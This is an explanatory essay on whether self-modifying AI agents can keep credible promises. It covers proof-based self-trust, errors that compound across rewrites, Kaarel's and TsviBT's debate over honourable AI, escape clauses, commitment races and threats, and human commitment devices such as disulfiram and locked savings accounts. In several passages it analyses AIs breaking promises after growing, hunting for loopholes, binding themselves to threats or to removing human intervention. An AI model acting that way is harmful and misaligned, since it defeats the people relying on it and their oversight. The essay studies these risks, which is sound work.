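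Weaver's solution replaces truth with assertibility. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. An agent may act if it can prove that its action makes success assertible, or makes it assertible that success is assertible, and so on up to some number of steps. Each agent can accept its successor's standard because its own number is one higher. Ordinary whole numbers can't go down by one forever, so Weaver uses symbols that have no definite values. The solution is consistent, but nobody could program those symbols into a machine as ordinary quantities.

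He also suggests restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, so that the improved parts only think and don't act. For Alice's promise, the AI could leave the part that pays her unchanged and improve everything else. The improved parts might still give the unchanged part false information, but the AI would no longer have to prove that every future decision was sound.

The obstacle may matter less for real AIs, which probably won't reason by proof, according to *If Anyone Builds It*. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They prove that such an agent can lack any reason to modify itself even when it can't predict exactly what its later selves will do. A useful result has to allow for this uncertainty, because an AI that could predict a smarter successor's every decision would have little need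 to build one.

But their proof relies on strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one of the agent's responses, and the agent has to estimate how good its later choices will be as accurately as if it already knew them. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They expect future work to relax the limit on modifications without removing it, because an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is when most of its consequences are always still to come. The same problem applies to a promise meant to last forever.

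### Small errors that grow

An AI that doesn't insist on proof will sometimes make mistakes about itself. Everitt and colleagues proved that being able to self-modify does no harm to a perfectly rational agent. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2021) shows that this isn't true of imperfect agents. The damage doesn't grow over time if the agent has slightly wrong values, an inaccurate picture of its environment or the wrong rate of discounting the future, but it can grow exponentially if the agent doesn't always choose the best action.

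This could happen to a promise. Suppose the AI values each step at 0.9 times the one before, and sometimes settles for an option up to 0.1 points worse than the best. It might replace itself with a version that, from the next step, settles for options up to 0.111 points worse, since a loss of 0.111 one step ahead counts as only 0.1 now. That version might accept a successor that tolerates a loss of 0.123. After 22 such steps, the AI would tolerate a loss of just over 1 point. It might then cheat Alice, which loses it 1 point, even though every version stayed within its own limit.

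The number of changes matters too, even if the errors don't build on each other. If an AI modifies itself a billion times, with a one-in-a-billion chance of losing the promise each time, it has a 37% chance of still having the promise at the end, barely above Alice's threshold of 1/3.

### Whether a promise survives growth

An AI that grew from human ability to far beyond it would change in almost every respect, and *If Anyone Builds It* argues that its promises would not survive. On this view, human honour is an evolutionary shortcut. Keeping promises earns people a good reputation, but the benefits come late, and it was easier for evolution to give people an instinctive dislike of cheating than the ability to judge when honesty would benefit them. According to the site, AI training would probably not happen to find the same shortcut.

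The site also discusses an AI trained specifically to keep deals. Even if the training worked and the AI kept some related preference as it grew, that preference would probably, according to the site, resemble deal-keeping only as much as a taste for ice cream resembles a desire for children. Ice cream satisfies an evolved appetite without serving the purpose for which the appetite evolved. Similarly, a superintelligence with a distorted liking for kept promises might satisfy it in a way that was no use to Alice.

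A weaker AI that really wanted to bind its later self might also be unable to, because the smarter version is, in the site's view, a different person. Most adults don't feel obliged to keep promises they made when they were four. According to the site, this comparison shouldn't be pressed too far, but there is a real difference between the young mind that makes a deal and the mature one that understands much more when it decides whether the deal still holds.

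In the forum post *Honorable AI*, Kaarel argues that an AI could make a lasting promise. He imagines people finding an AI of about human intelligence and offering it half the universe if it prevents anyone from building other advanced AIs for 1,000 years. After agreeing, the AI might have to become much more capable to do the job, and keep its word for what feels to it like more than a million years.

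The post's argument requires the AI to have two traits. First, it never lies, and it never tries to confuse itself so that it can say something false in good conscience. Second, it can turn itself into an agent that will do a particular thing, and it can tell whether it has succeeded. When people make the offer, the AI can truthfully say either "no" or "yes", and it prefers the deal to nothing. Because it won't lie, it has to make itself into an agent that will keep the promise before it says "yes". This change is in effect a rewrite.

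Kaarel accepts that growth could lead the AI to break its promise. He thinks a randomly chosen person with many options for rapid self-improvement would probably ruin their character, and might come to see friends and family much as they used to see ants. But he thinks a careful mind could avoid this, and that the AI might not need to grow much. A very able human-level mind that ran 100 times faster and could copy itself might be enough.

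Kaarel tentatively guesses that fewer than 100,000 people alive today could keep such a promise to aliens, and perhaps fewer than 100. He can't name anyone he is more than 90% confident would keep it, and he doubts that he could honestly make the promise himself without years of practice. He also expects that AIs trained directly on tests of integrity would almost always fail to act honourably in the situation that matters. If he is right, developers couldn't produce integrity by fine-tuning an AI on examples of kept promises.

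In the discussion below the post, Kaarel separates two ways that a mind might stop being honourable as it grows. It might stop being honest in new dealings with those who can't read its thoughts, or it might abandon commitments it has already made. Only the second would break the deal. A commenter, TsviBT, thinks that abandoning commitments is also quite likely, and sometimes right. If he had made a promise to baby-eating aliens, he would reconsider it once he was smarter, because he would want fewer babies eaten.

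TsviBT then asks about an agent that has promised a solar system to a paperclip maximiser. The agent realises on reflection that it could take the solar system back without losing anything else, and that all other reasonable agents would approve. Kaarel replies that he could make a commitment that would survive this discovery by remaking part of himself to care about what he was committing to, as someone might commit to a career as a circus artist or to taking over the family business. TsviBT considers that kind of commitment beautiful but human, with little to do with deals between minds that aren't friends.

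Much of this dispute depends on whether the agent holds its promise as a conclusion or as a final goal. If the agent concluded that keeping the promise was wise, a better reasoner may conclude otherwise. This fits the comparison with a four-year-old, who never made the promise part of what they would want as an adult. If keeping the promise is a final goal, better reasoning gives the agent better ways to keep it and no reason to drop it. *If Anyone Builds It* counters that training can't install the right goal accurately enough. Evidence from fine-tuning supports that doubt for today's methods, but it doesn't show that no method could work.

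Even the site says that weaker AIs may keep deals, so both sides allow that an AI might keep a promise that falls due before it has improved much. Kaarel suggests that the AI could promise not to improve itself very far until it has finished its task. Alice could ask for the same promise. The AI would give up little if she expected her reward next week, but a great deal if she had to wait ten years while its rivals improved.

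## What the agent gives up, and the danger of binding too early

An AI that has made its promise binding must keep it even if circumstances change. So far, the reward has always cost the AI 2 points, the difference between 8 and 6. Suppose that it usually does, but that with probability *q* something goes wrong after Alice has moved, and paying her then costs 22. For example, the AI's power supply might fail, and it might need the reward money for repairs. If it pays her anyway, it ends with 8 − 22 = −14.

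### The price of a rigid promise

An AI that has bound itself to pay whatever happens expects 6(1 − *q*) − 14*q* = 6 − 20*q*, measured by its old goal, where *q* is the chance of an emergency. Without a promise it gets 2, so a rigid promise is worth making only if *q* is below 0.2. The fixed rule kept the AI to its promise when cheating became worth 10, but it is a bad choice for an AI that often has emergencies.

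The other party may also be able to increase the agent's losses. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that others can exploit an agent that commits itself to an inflexible, cooperative course. It gives the example of "Endless Shrimp", an offer that some people blame for the restaurant chain Red Lobster's bankruptcy.

The obvious remedy is an escape clause, a condition under which the AI no longer has to keep its promise. If the AI promises the reward except when giving it would lose the AI 22 points, its expected payoff is 6(1 − *q*) + 8*q*, or 6 + 2*q*. Alice gets her reward with probability 1 − *q*, so her expected payoff from Nice is 3(1 − *q*), and she accepts as long as *q* is at most 2/3. When *q* is 0.1, the clause lowers Alice's expected payoff by 0.3 points and raises the AI's by 2.2.

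This works if Alice can see how much the AI would lose by giving the reward. If she can't, and nothing stops the AI from invoking the clause falsely, it will report a failed power supply every time and keep its 8 points. Alice expects this and plays Mean, so the AI gets only 2 points again.

### Excuses that nobody else can check

A court or a smart contract can't measure how many points the AI would lose by rewarding Alice either, but it can check whether she received her reward. Suppose it takes 3 points from the AI whenever she didn't. The AI then rewards her in normal conditions, because 6 is more than 5, and accepts the penalty in an emergency, because 5 is more than −14. Any penalty between 2 and 22 points produces this behavior, and nobody has to inspect the power supply. The drawback is that the AI incurs the penalty exactly when its excuse is genuine.

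A penalty written into the AI's own goal also separates ordinary times from emergencies, and the AI gives up less. An AI that has lowered its score for withholding the reward from 8 to 5 still gives the reward in ordinary times and withholds it in an emergency. By its old goal, it still gets 8 in an emergency, because the 3-point penalty exists only in its new scoring. The table compares the options.

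| Form of the promise | Worth to the AI by its old goal | If *q* = 0.1 | If *q* = 0.3 | Worth to Alice if *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Rigid | 6 − 20*q* | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Outside penalty of 3 for not paying | 6 − *q* | 5.9 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Penalty of 3 in the AI's own goal | 6 + 2*q* | 6.2 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| Escape clause that the AI invokes honestly | 6 + 2*q* | 6.2 | 6.6 | 2.7 |

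The last two rows are equal, so in this version of the game the AI gains nothing by also making itself honest about a clause. A modest penalty gives it the same freedom and also covers emergencies that nobody foresaw when writing the promise, whereas a clause covers only the ones it lists.

Honesty becomes useful when a bad reason for not paying is as strong as a good one. Suppose a rival offers the AI a bribe worth 22 to leave Alice unpaid. With a penalty of 3, the AI would take the bribe, just as it would skip the payment if its power supply failed. With a penalty of 30, it would pay Alice in both cases. To skip the payment in an emergency but refuse the bribe, the AI needs a large penalty that it waives only when the power supply has really failed. An outside penalty can't work this way because nobody outside knows what happened. The AI does know, so by rewriting its goals it can make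 its promise depend on facts that only it can see.

Alice is then relying on the AI's judgement as well as its honesty. Suppose the AI loses 3 points in its new scoring whenever it invokes the clause and turns out to be wrong, and it thinks there is a probability *x* that paying would cost 22. Invoking the clause is worth 8 − 3(1 − *x*) to it, and paying is worth 6 − 20*x*, so it invokes the clause whenever *x* is above 1/23, or about 4%. Even an AI that never lied could therefore leave Alice unpaid when it thought an emergency was very unlikely. Raising the penalty to 24 would make it pay unless it thought an emergency was more likely than not.

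Penalising only deliberate lies would be worse, because the AI would then gain by not checking its power supply carefully. If Alice deals with the AI often, she can at least count how many times it fails to pay. An honest AI that has emergencies one time in ten would fail to pay 6 or more times in 20 deals only about 1% of the time.

The AI could also ask Alice to release it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends research on agents that can renegotiate their commitments fairly when circumstances change. In an emergency, the AI might give up 3 to offer her something else worth 3 to her. That would leave it with 5 instead of −14, and she would lose nothing by agreeing. But if the AI is strictly bound to pay, she can refuse and ask for something that makes it give up 21, since it would still lose less than by keeping its word.

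### Flexibility in economic theory

Economists have studied the conflict between keeping options open and closing them off for decades. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers people who choose a set of options now and pick one option from it later. Someone with a preference for flexibility always finds a set at least as good as any part of it, and may strictly prefer two sets combined to either alone.

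Once Alice has moved, the AI with the penalty of 3 in its own goal prefers to have both options, paying and withholding. With *q* at 0.1, its new scoring puts having both at 5.9, being able only to withhold at 5, and being able only to pay at 4. Before she moves, the original AI prefers being able only to pay. It gets 4 that way and 2 if it can do either, because Alice responds to the options she sees.

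*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's analysis to agents who want flexibility in some situations and commitment in others. Such an agent behaves as if it had consistent beliefs about the preferences it might have later. Unlike most agents, an AI planning a rewrite can choose some of those later preferences itself.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, ask how a person who is tempted to overspend should restrict their own future choices. The person will later learn how urgently they need money, represented by *θ*. In advance, they value spending *c* and saving *k* at *θU*(*c*) + *W*(*k*), where *U* and *W* measure the benefits of spending and saving. When the time comes, they value them at *θU*(*c*) + *βW*(*k*), where *β* is below 1 if they are tempted. They want to be able to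 spend more when the need is urgent, but temptation will incline them to overspend whether or not it is.

If outsiders could verify the need, a contract could depend on it and the problem would disappear, just as an escape clause works when Alice can see the AI's costs. If only the person knows, they have to trade one goal against the other. Suppose *θ* is either 0.8 or 1.2. Amador and colleagues conclude that when *β* is at most 2/3 (0.8/1.2), the best restriction makes the person save the same amount in both cases. When temptation is weaker, some freedom is worth keeping, and when it is weak enough, no restriction on the ideal plan is needed. Flexibility is most valuable when real needs differ greatly and temptation is small. The promise game favours flexibility because the AI's costs are 20 points apart and it is tempted by only 2.

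Amador and colleagues also asked whether the best arrangement should ever destroy money to keep people honest, and concluded that with two levels of need it should not. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, corrected this by showing that it sometimes should, and that the loss can even fall on the person with the greatest need. The outside penalty on the AI falls the same way, because only an AI in a real emergency ever suffers it.

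### What an honest agent can no longer hide

Instead of making itself honest only about an escape clause, an AI might consider the simpler step of making itself honest about everything, but Miller and colleagues describe a case in which it would regret that.

The AGI in their example will have to defend a castle that is equally likely to turn out strong or weak, and only the AGI will know which. An attacker who knows the castle is strong leaves it alone, and one who knows it is weak destroys it. An unsure attacker raids the surrounding fields, which does a little damage. Let these outcomes be worth 10, 0 and 8 to the AGI.

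If everyone knows that the AGI can lie, the attacker has no reason to believe what it says about the castle. The attacker stays unsure and raids the fields, so the AGI gets 8 every time. If everyone knows that the AGI can't lie, it will say so when its castle is strong, because the attacker will believe it. When its castle is weak, it can admit this or say nothing. But the attacker knows that an AGI with a strong castle would have spoken, so it infers from silence that the castle is weak and destroys it. The honest AGI gets 10 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages 5.

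Economists call this unravelling, and it also happens with more than two kinds of castle. If strength ran from 1 to 10, the owner of a castle of strength 10 would announce it. Silence would then imply a strength of at most 9, so the owner of a 9 would speak too, and so on until only the owner of the weakest castle stayed silent.

The AGI could keep its 8 points by also binding itself never to discuss the castle. It would have to do this before learning how strong the castle was, because an AGI with a strong castle gains 2 points by speaking. The rule would also have to cover questions whose answers would indirectly reveal the castle's strength, such as whether the AGI was about to hire builders.

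The AI that deals with Alice has a smaller version of the problem. When it honestly invokes its escape clause, it tells her, and perhaps anyone watching the account, that its power supply has failed. An AI that accepts a penalty instead reveals only that paying would have cost more than the penalty. A rival could also offer a generous deal with a clause about the castle to learn the castle's strength, and an AI that declined might look weak. An AI that wants to be trusted therefore does better to commit to being truthful about specific deals, and to choose those deals before it has anything to hide.

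### Demanding eighty dollars out of a hundred

Alice and the AI both gain from a credible promise, but they can still disagree over its terms. Alice accepts any clause that gives her at least a 1/3 chance of the reward. If the AI writes the clause, it can promise to pay in only one case out of three. The AI then gets about 7.3 and Alice gets 1, no better than playing Mean. If Alice could first bind herself to refuse any excuse except a genuine emergency, then with *q* at 0.1 the AI would get 6.2 and she would get 2.7. Binding oneself helps make a deal possible, and it can also help either side take more of the gains.

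Miller and colleagues isolate this second use. Two agents have to split $100, and if they can't agree, both get nothing. One of them has rewritten its utility function so that it suffers enormously if it gets less than $80. The other will probably let it have the $80, because $20 is better than nothing. But if both have made the same change, neither will accept the $20 the other would leave it, and both get nothing.

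| Pair | First agent gets | Second agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both flexible | $50 | $50 |
| First demands $80, second flexible | $80 | $20 |
| Both demand $80 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose agents meet at random and developers copy whichever kind earns more. If a share *x* of agents make the demand, a demanding agent averages 80(1 − *x*) dollars and a flexible one averages 20*x* + 50(1 − *x*). These averages are equal when *x* is 0.6. At that point, both agents get nothing in 36% of meetings, and every agent averages $32, compared with $50 if none had made the change.

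The demand is much safer for an agent that makes it first and lets the other see it. The other agent then does better by staying flexible and taking $20 than by copying the demand and getting nothing. Going first is worth $60 more than going second, so both agents have a reason to hurry. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a possible "arms race" of this kind among AI assistants from different companies. An assistant that is better at committing itself will tend to get its way for its user, possibly leaving other people worse off. It is like a driver heading for a collision who throws the steering wheel out of the car in full view of the other driver, forcing the other to swerve.

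The easiest commitments to make may also be the most likely to clash. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes unconditional commitments, such as "I will take $80", from conditional ones, which depend on what others do. Conditional commitments are usually much harder to construct because they bind the agent to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. But they can support precise promises and, unlike unconditional commitments, can solve the prisoner's dilemma. An agent in a hurry will be tempted to make an unconditional commitment instead.

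### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this hurry could end in disaster. He considers agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how the present situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they care enough about their reputation. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control the others.

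Being "first" here depends on the order in which each agent learns about the others, not on clock time. An agent gives way to whatever commitments it has learned of by the time it decides, so one that thinks for longer may lose, because it finds out about more commitments before making its own. As a group, the agents would do better to learn more about the world and each other before committing, but each one gains by committing while it still knows little.

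In Kokotajlo's main example, two AGIs think briefly about this problem and then rewrite themselves to punish severely anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than your share under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Years later the AGIs meet, discover the difference and are locked into all-out war.

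The two solutions agree in simple cases, so the difference could go unnoticed. Suppose the agents are splitting $100 but the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution still gives them $50 each. The other solution divides the money in proportion to the most each could hope for, which is $100 for the first and $50 for the second, so the first gets $66.67 and the second gets $33.33. Each would see the other's honest idea of a fair split as an attempt to take about $17 too much.

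One objection is that agents clever enough to rewrite themselves would foresee this danger. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit before they are clever enough, so they may make mistakes that people would have avoided, or that nobody has thought of. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that people can't commit themselves to lifelong revenge at will, but an AGI might do so by altering its code. Some AGIs may also be harder to retaliate against than people and care less about their reputation. He describes a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to bind herself to the threat.

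Kokotajlo also warns about the decision rules that seemed to let an AI keep its promises without rewriting its goals. An AI that adopts an updateless decision theory commits itself at once to every policy that looks best by its present beliefs, even if some of those beliefs are mistaken. He once resolved to be updateless himself and is now glad that he couldn't make the resolution binding.

He presents all this only as a possibility, and it depends on how much an agent loses by waiting. Suppose the agent that could demand $80 doesn't yet know whether its partner has an alternative worth $30. If half of all partners do, demanding $80 fails half the time and yields $40 on average. An agent that waited to find out could demand $80 or $70 accordingly and average $75, unless its partner committed first and left it with $20. Waiting is better as long as the chance that the partner commits first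 is below about 64%.

The argument also assumes that others can see an early commitment and that the commitment lasts. Both conditions are hard to meet for the AIs that would be in the greatest hurry to commit. An early AI may be too opaque for others to verify that it has bound itself, and a demand that nobody believes only loses it deals. The reasons to doubt that an AI's promises would survive its growth apply equally to its early demands. But a lasting demand can still cause harm if others don't know about it, because each side may then commit itself without knowing that the other has done so.

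A human in the loop could stop an agent from acting on a bad commitment, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that some commitments are credible only to the extent that a human can't intervene. This gives people a reason to hand the decision over completely. The paper's example is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union built to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. A human who can intervene may still fail to. In 2003, operators of an automated American missile defence system in Iraq had one minute to override it. They trusted its judgement, and it shot down a British plane, killing both people on board.

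### Refusing an unfair demand some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who helped develop functional decision theory, thinks sensible agents would not get into such races. Suppose someone demands $6 out of $10, and you think $5 each is fair. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6 and otherwise let the deal fail. The other side then averages just under $5, so it gains nothing by asking for more than its fair share. In general, the agent accepts an unfair demand with a probability slightly below the fair share divided by the demand.

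Against an agent that demands $80 of $100, the probability of accepting is just under 50/80, or 62.5%. The demanding agent then averages slightly less than $50, so it gains nothing from its rewrite. The other agent averages about $12.50, instead of the $20 it would get by giving in. Once the demand has been made, an agent that only compares consequences will take the $20. The other agent therefore has to be committed to the policy, either through a rewrite or through its decision theory, and the policy deters only those who know about it.

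How well Yudkowsky's policy does depends on how many partners can still be deterred. Suppose a share *s* of them have already bound themselves to demand $80, and the rest will make whatever demand pays best. An agent known to give in gets $20 from every partner. An agent known to follow the policy gets $12.50 from those already bound and $50 from the others, for an average of 50 − 37.5*s* dollars. The policy does better if fewer than 80% of partners have already bound themselves.

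Critics object that the other side can reason in the same way. It could decide that $80 is its fair share and refuse lower offers just often enough to make them unprofitable, hoping that you will adjust to it. Yudkowsky answers that a sensible agent should never reward this, so nobody would have a reason to try it. His answer works if the other side chose its policy by predicting yours, but not against an agent that fixed its idea of fairness earlier or expects you to adjust. Kokotajlo's worry therefore remains for AIs that bind themselves before working out a policy like Yudkowsky's.

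The policy does make honest disagreements much less damaging. If the AGI that favours the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution asks for its $66.67, the other accepts with a probability just under 75%. About a quarter of their deals fail, which is wasteful but much better than war. *Cooperative Oracles*, a forum post on bargaining, develops a formal version of Yudkowsky's idea in which each player has a "fair set", the outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

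The agents could even avoid the failed deals if both were willing to waste some money. Each could receive the amount that the *other* considers its fair share. The first AGI would get $50 and the second $33.33, and they would throw away the remaining $16.67. Neither gains by exaggerating its own claim, and the second does better than the $25 it would average by refusing a quarter of the time. But this works only if both agents will settle for less than they asked for, so an agent that has rewritten itself never to accept less than $80 can't take part.

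It is also difficult to define what such an agent should resist. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI might rewrite itself to suffer whenever it gives in to blackmail, so that nobody bothers to try. But they can't find a clear line between blackmail, the demand for $80, a reasonable request for $50 and a barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. The AGI would also want to remain able to bribe some of its enemies into joining it. It would treat ordinary prices as attacks if its definition were slightly too broad, and others could exploit a definition that was too narrow.

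### Why promises may be easier than threats

If a threat were as easy to make credible as a promise, the AI would prefer the threat. Suppose it binds itself to punish Alice for playing Mean. If she believes it and plays Nice, the AI doesn't have to punish her, and it gets 8. With a promise it would get 6, because it would have to reward her each time she played Nice.

But if Alice plays Mean despite the threat, and the AI loses 4 points by punishing her, it ends with −2. The threat is then better than a promise she would certainly believe only if she would give in more than 80% of the time.

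The AI therefore needs Alice to be almost sure that the threat is real, and she has little reason to help it convince her. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* compares her position to that of a kidnapper's victim. A kidnapper can hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill his hostages unless he gets what he wants, because people have designed legal devices for deals that both sides want.

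A victim sometimes wants to verify a threat. Suppose Alice gets 0 for Nice without a reward, 1 for Mean, and −4 if the AI punishes her. If the AI has already either bound itself or decided to bluff, she gains by finding out which, because she can then give in to a real threat and ignore a false one. Kavka's deterrence puzzle depends on an enemy whose spies are trying to learn whether the nation really would retaliate.

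Her reason for not looking applies earlier, before the AIs choose whether to bind themselves. If they know that she always checks, each of them gains by binding itself to a real threat, and she always ends with 0. If they know that she never checks and always plays Mean, a threat gains them nothing, so only those that were already committed will carry one out. If these are a share *s* of the AIs she meets, she averages 1 − 5*s*, which is better than 0 when *s* is below 1/5. Refusing to look is then her own commitment device. Promises create no such conflict, because checking tells her whom to trust and gives more AIs a reason to be trustworthy.

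Parfit reached a related conclusion about people who can't deceive each other. He thought they would probably do best to become trustworthy and to ignore threats. He distinguished threats, which would hurt both sides if carried out, from warnings, which would hurt only the person warned. The risk, as in his coconut example, is meeting someone who is already committed to carrying out threats and has forgotten that they no longer work.

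Simple automatic devices are the exception, since they can make a threat credible without the victim's help. But *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that they can't adapt to unforeseen events, and that unusual weather has contributed to mistaken near-launches of nuclear weapons. Automatic devices also suit threats better than trade, since few worthwhile deals are simple enough for them to carry out. And a device deters only those who know it exists. The Soviet Union seems to have overlooked this, since it said little about its own device.

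A victim can also limit the damage by, for instance, adopting a surrogate goal that draws threats onto something harmless. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maker that goes further and tries to profit from its enemies. It visibly rewrites itself so that green paperclips cause it enormous distress. Anyone who wants to hurt it will then make green paperclips, which serve its original goal as well as any others. The plan works only if enemies can see the new goal but don't ask why the AI adopted it, and the AI suffers whenever they make green paperclips.

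## How people bind themselves, and where the parallel fails

People can't edit their goals, but they have found other ways to bind themselves, and economists and doctors have tested some of them. The most famous example comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. He knows the song will change what he wants, so he makes sure beforehand that he can't act on the new desire. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster built a theory of precommitment around this story.

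Some commitment devices, such as being tied up with rope, remove options. Others attach a penalty to an option, make the body react badly to it, or change how much the person wants it.

| What the device changes | Human example | What the person can still do | Closest equivalent in the promise game |
|---|---|---|---|
| The options | Ulysses at the mast | Nothing but struggle | A smart contract that pays Alice automatically |
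| The price | A deposit that a smoker loses by smoking | Smoke and lose the money | An outside penalty of more than 2 points |
| The body | Disulfiram, a drug that makes alcohol sickening | Drink and be ill, or stop taking the drug | A built-in mechanism that cuts the AI's computing power if it cheats |
| The wants | Religious training, guilt, anger | Act otherwise, with less wish to | A rewritten goal |

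Disulfiram changes the person physically but doesn't change the wish to drink. The body breaks alcohol down into acetaldehyde, a toxin that an enzyme normally clears quickly. Disulfiram disables the enzyme, so even a small drink can cause flushing, nausea, vomiting and a racing heart. The effect can last up to two weeks after the last dose. Someone who wants to drink safely therefore has to stop taking the drug days ahead, and the craving may pass in the meantime.

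Disulfiram's weakness is that the patient has to keep taking it. Fuller and colleagues (1986) gave 605 American veterans a full dose, a dose too small to work, or none. The men on the full dose were no more likely than the others to stay sober for the year, and only about a fifth of all the men took their treatment as directed. Having a partner or nurse watch the patient take the pill seems to help. Skinner and colleagues (2014) pooled 22 trials and found a benefit when patients knew what they were taking, but not when they didn't. This makes sense because the belief that drinking will make them ill is what deters patients, and a patient who thinks a pill might be disulfiram has the same reason to avoid alcohol whether it is or not.

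Changing what a person wants takes longer. Pascal advised people who couldn't make themselves believe in God to act as if they did, by taking holy water and having masses said, until belief followed. Catholic religious orders formalize this kind of training. A candidate spends at least a year as a novice and at least three under temporary vows before making permanent ones, which gives the candidate and the order time to find out whether the training has worked. An AI could similarly adopt a rewrite that lapses after a year, and make it permanent only after others had seen how it behaved. The delay would put it at a disadvantage in a commitment race.

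### Locks and deposits

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports a field experiment on a commitment device, a savings account that a rural bank in the Philippines kept locked until the client reached a date or savings target they had chosen. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so clients earned nothing extra for accepting the lock. The bank offered it to 710 randomly chosen clients, and 202 of them (28%) opened one. Clients could withdraw early only with a hospital bill, a death certificate or proof that they had moved away, and nobody did so in the first six months.

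After a year, people offered the account had increased their savings by 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group had, a gain of about 81% of their initial savings. The estimate was imprecise and statistically significant only at the weakest conventional level. The bank had also sent salespeople to encourage a third group to save, without offering them the locked account. Compared with that group, the gain was 288 pesos, which could have been chance. There is stronger evidence that the offer made people more likely to increase their savings at all, by 5.6 percentage points compared with those who were only visited.

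The lock prevented withdrawals but didn't require deposits, and half the clients made none after the first. Of the 62 who had chosen to save up to a fixed amount, only six reached it within a year. Ashraf and colleagues also noticed that a client short of the target could borrow the difference from a friend for five minutes, unlock the account and pay the friend back. They found no sign that anyone had done this, but an AI looking for a way out of a promise might search for such loopholes more thoroughly.

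Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, attached the penalty directly to the behaviour. Salespeople from the same bank approached smokers in the street and offered them an account to deposit money in for six months. Clients then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got their money back without interest. If they failed, the bank gave it to charity. About 11% of smokers accepted, and they deposited an average of 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time.

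The six-month test was easy to cheat, because the bank scheduled it up to four weeks ahead and a few days without smoking could be enough to pass. The researchers therefore relied on a surprise test at twelve months, when nobody had money at stake. In the control group, 8.9% to 14.7% passed. The pass rate was 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points higher among people who had been offered the account, a large effect given that nine out of ten of them turned it down. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people who missed the test.

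Even so, 66% of those who signed up failed to quit and lost their deposits. They may still have gained from trying, and several said they had smoked less. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary by a research network that studies anti-poverty programmes, notes that collectors also visited some clients regularly, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the money and how much from the visits.

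### Choosing a penalty that is too small

A failed commitment can leave a person worse off than no commitment. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, studied this with another Philippine bank and 913 low-income people who had a large expense coming up. Everyone made a savings plan. John offered half of them an account that required regular deposits and charged a penalty for falling behind. Clients set their own penalty, and the bank gave the money to charity. A quarter could choose the kind of locked account that Ashraf and colleagues had tested, and the rest were a control group.

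Take-up was 27% for the account with regular deposits and 42% for the locked one. By the date of the planned expense, about 130 days later on average, the offer of regular deposits had raised savings by 429 pesos over the control group, and the offer of the lock by 148. But 55% of the clients with regular deposits fell too far behind and paid a penalty of about a day's wage. More than half of them defaulted immediately after opening the account. Most clients either stopped at once or finished the whole plan, whereas one would expect defaults to be spread over the plan if they were caused by random bad luck.

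John's explanation is that clients underestimated their impatience. Suppose that saving 60 pesos will bring a benefit worth 80 pesos later, but when the time comes to save, a client will count later benefits at only half their value. Saving will then be worth 40 to her and cost 60, so she needs a penalty of at least 20 to make her save. If she wrongly expects to count later benefits at 70%, she thinks that saving will be worth 56 and that a penalty of 4 is enough. She doesn't want a larger one, because she would lose that too if she fell ill and couldn't save. When the time comes, she would rather lose the 4 pesos than save. She ends up with no savings and has 4 pesos less than if nobody had offered her the account.

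The data fit this account reasonably well. People who seemed more aware of their impatience were less likely to sign up, but those who did chose larger penalties and defaulted less often. In *When Commitment Fails*, a blog post written under the earlier name Hofmann, John reports that 80% of clients chose the smallest penalty allowed. John also compares results across other studies, including one by Kaur and colleagues in which data-entry workers could choose a contract that halved their day's pay if they missed a target. Those who chose it met the target 97.4% of the time. The penalty was large, and the workers had set themselves modest targets.

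If many people choose the wrong penalty, wanting a commitment is weak evidence that it suits them. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested this with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so the only sensible reason to choose it is to push oneself to go. The researchers then offered the reverse, $80 only for going *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, which hardly anyone should want.

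| Number of visits | Chose the contract to go more | Chose the contract to go less | Chose to go more, among those who chose to go less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64% | 34% | 89% |
| 12 | 49% | 31% | 67% |
| 16 | 32% | 27% | 50% |

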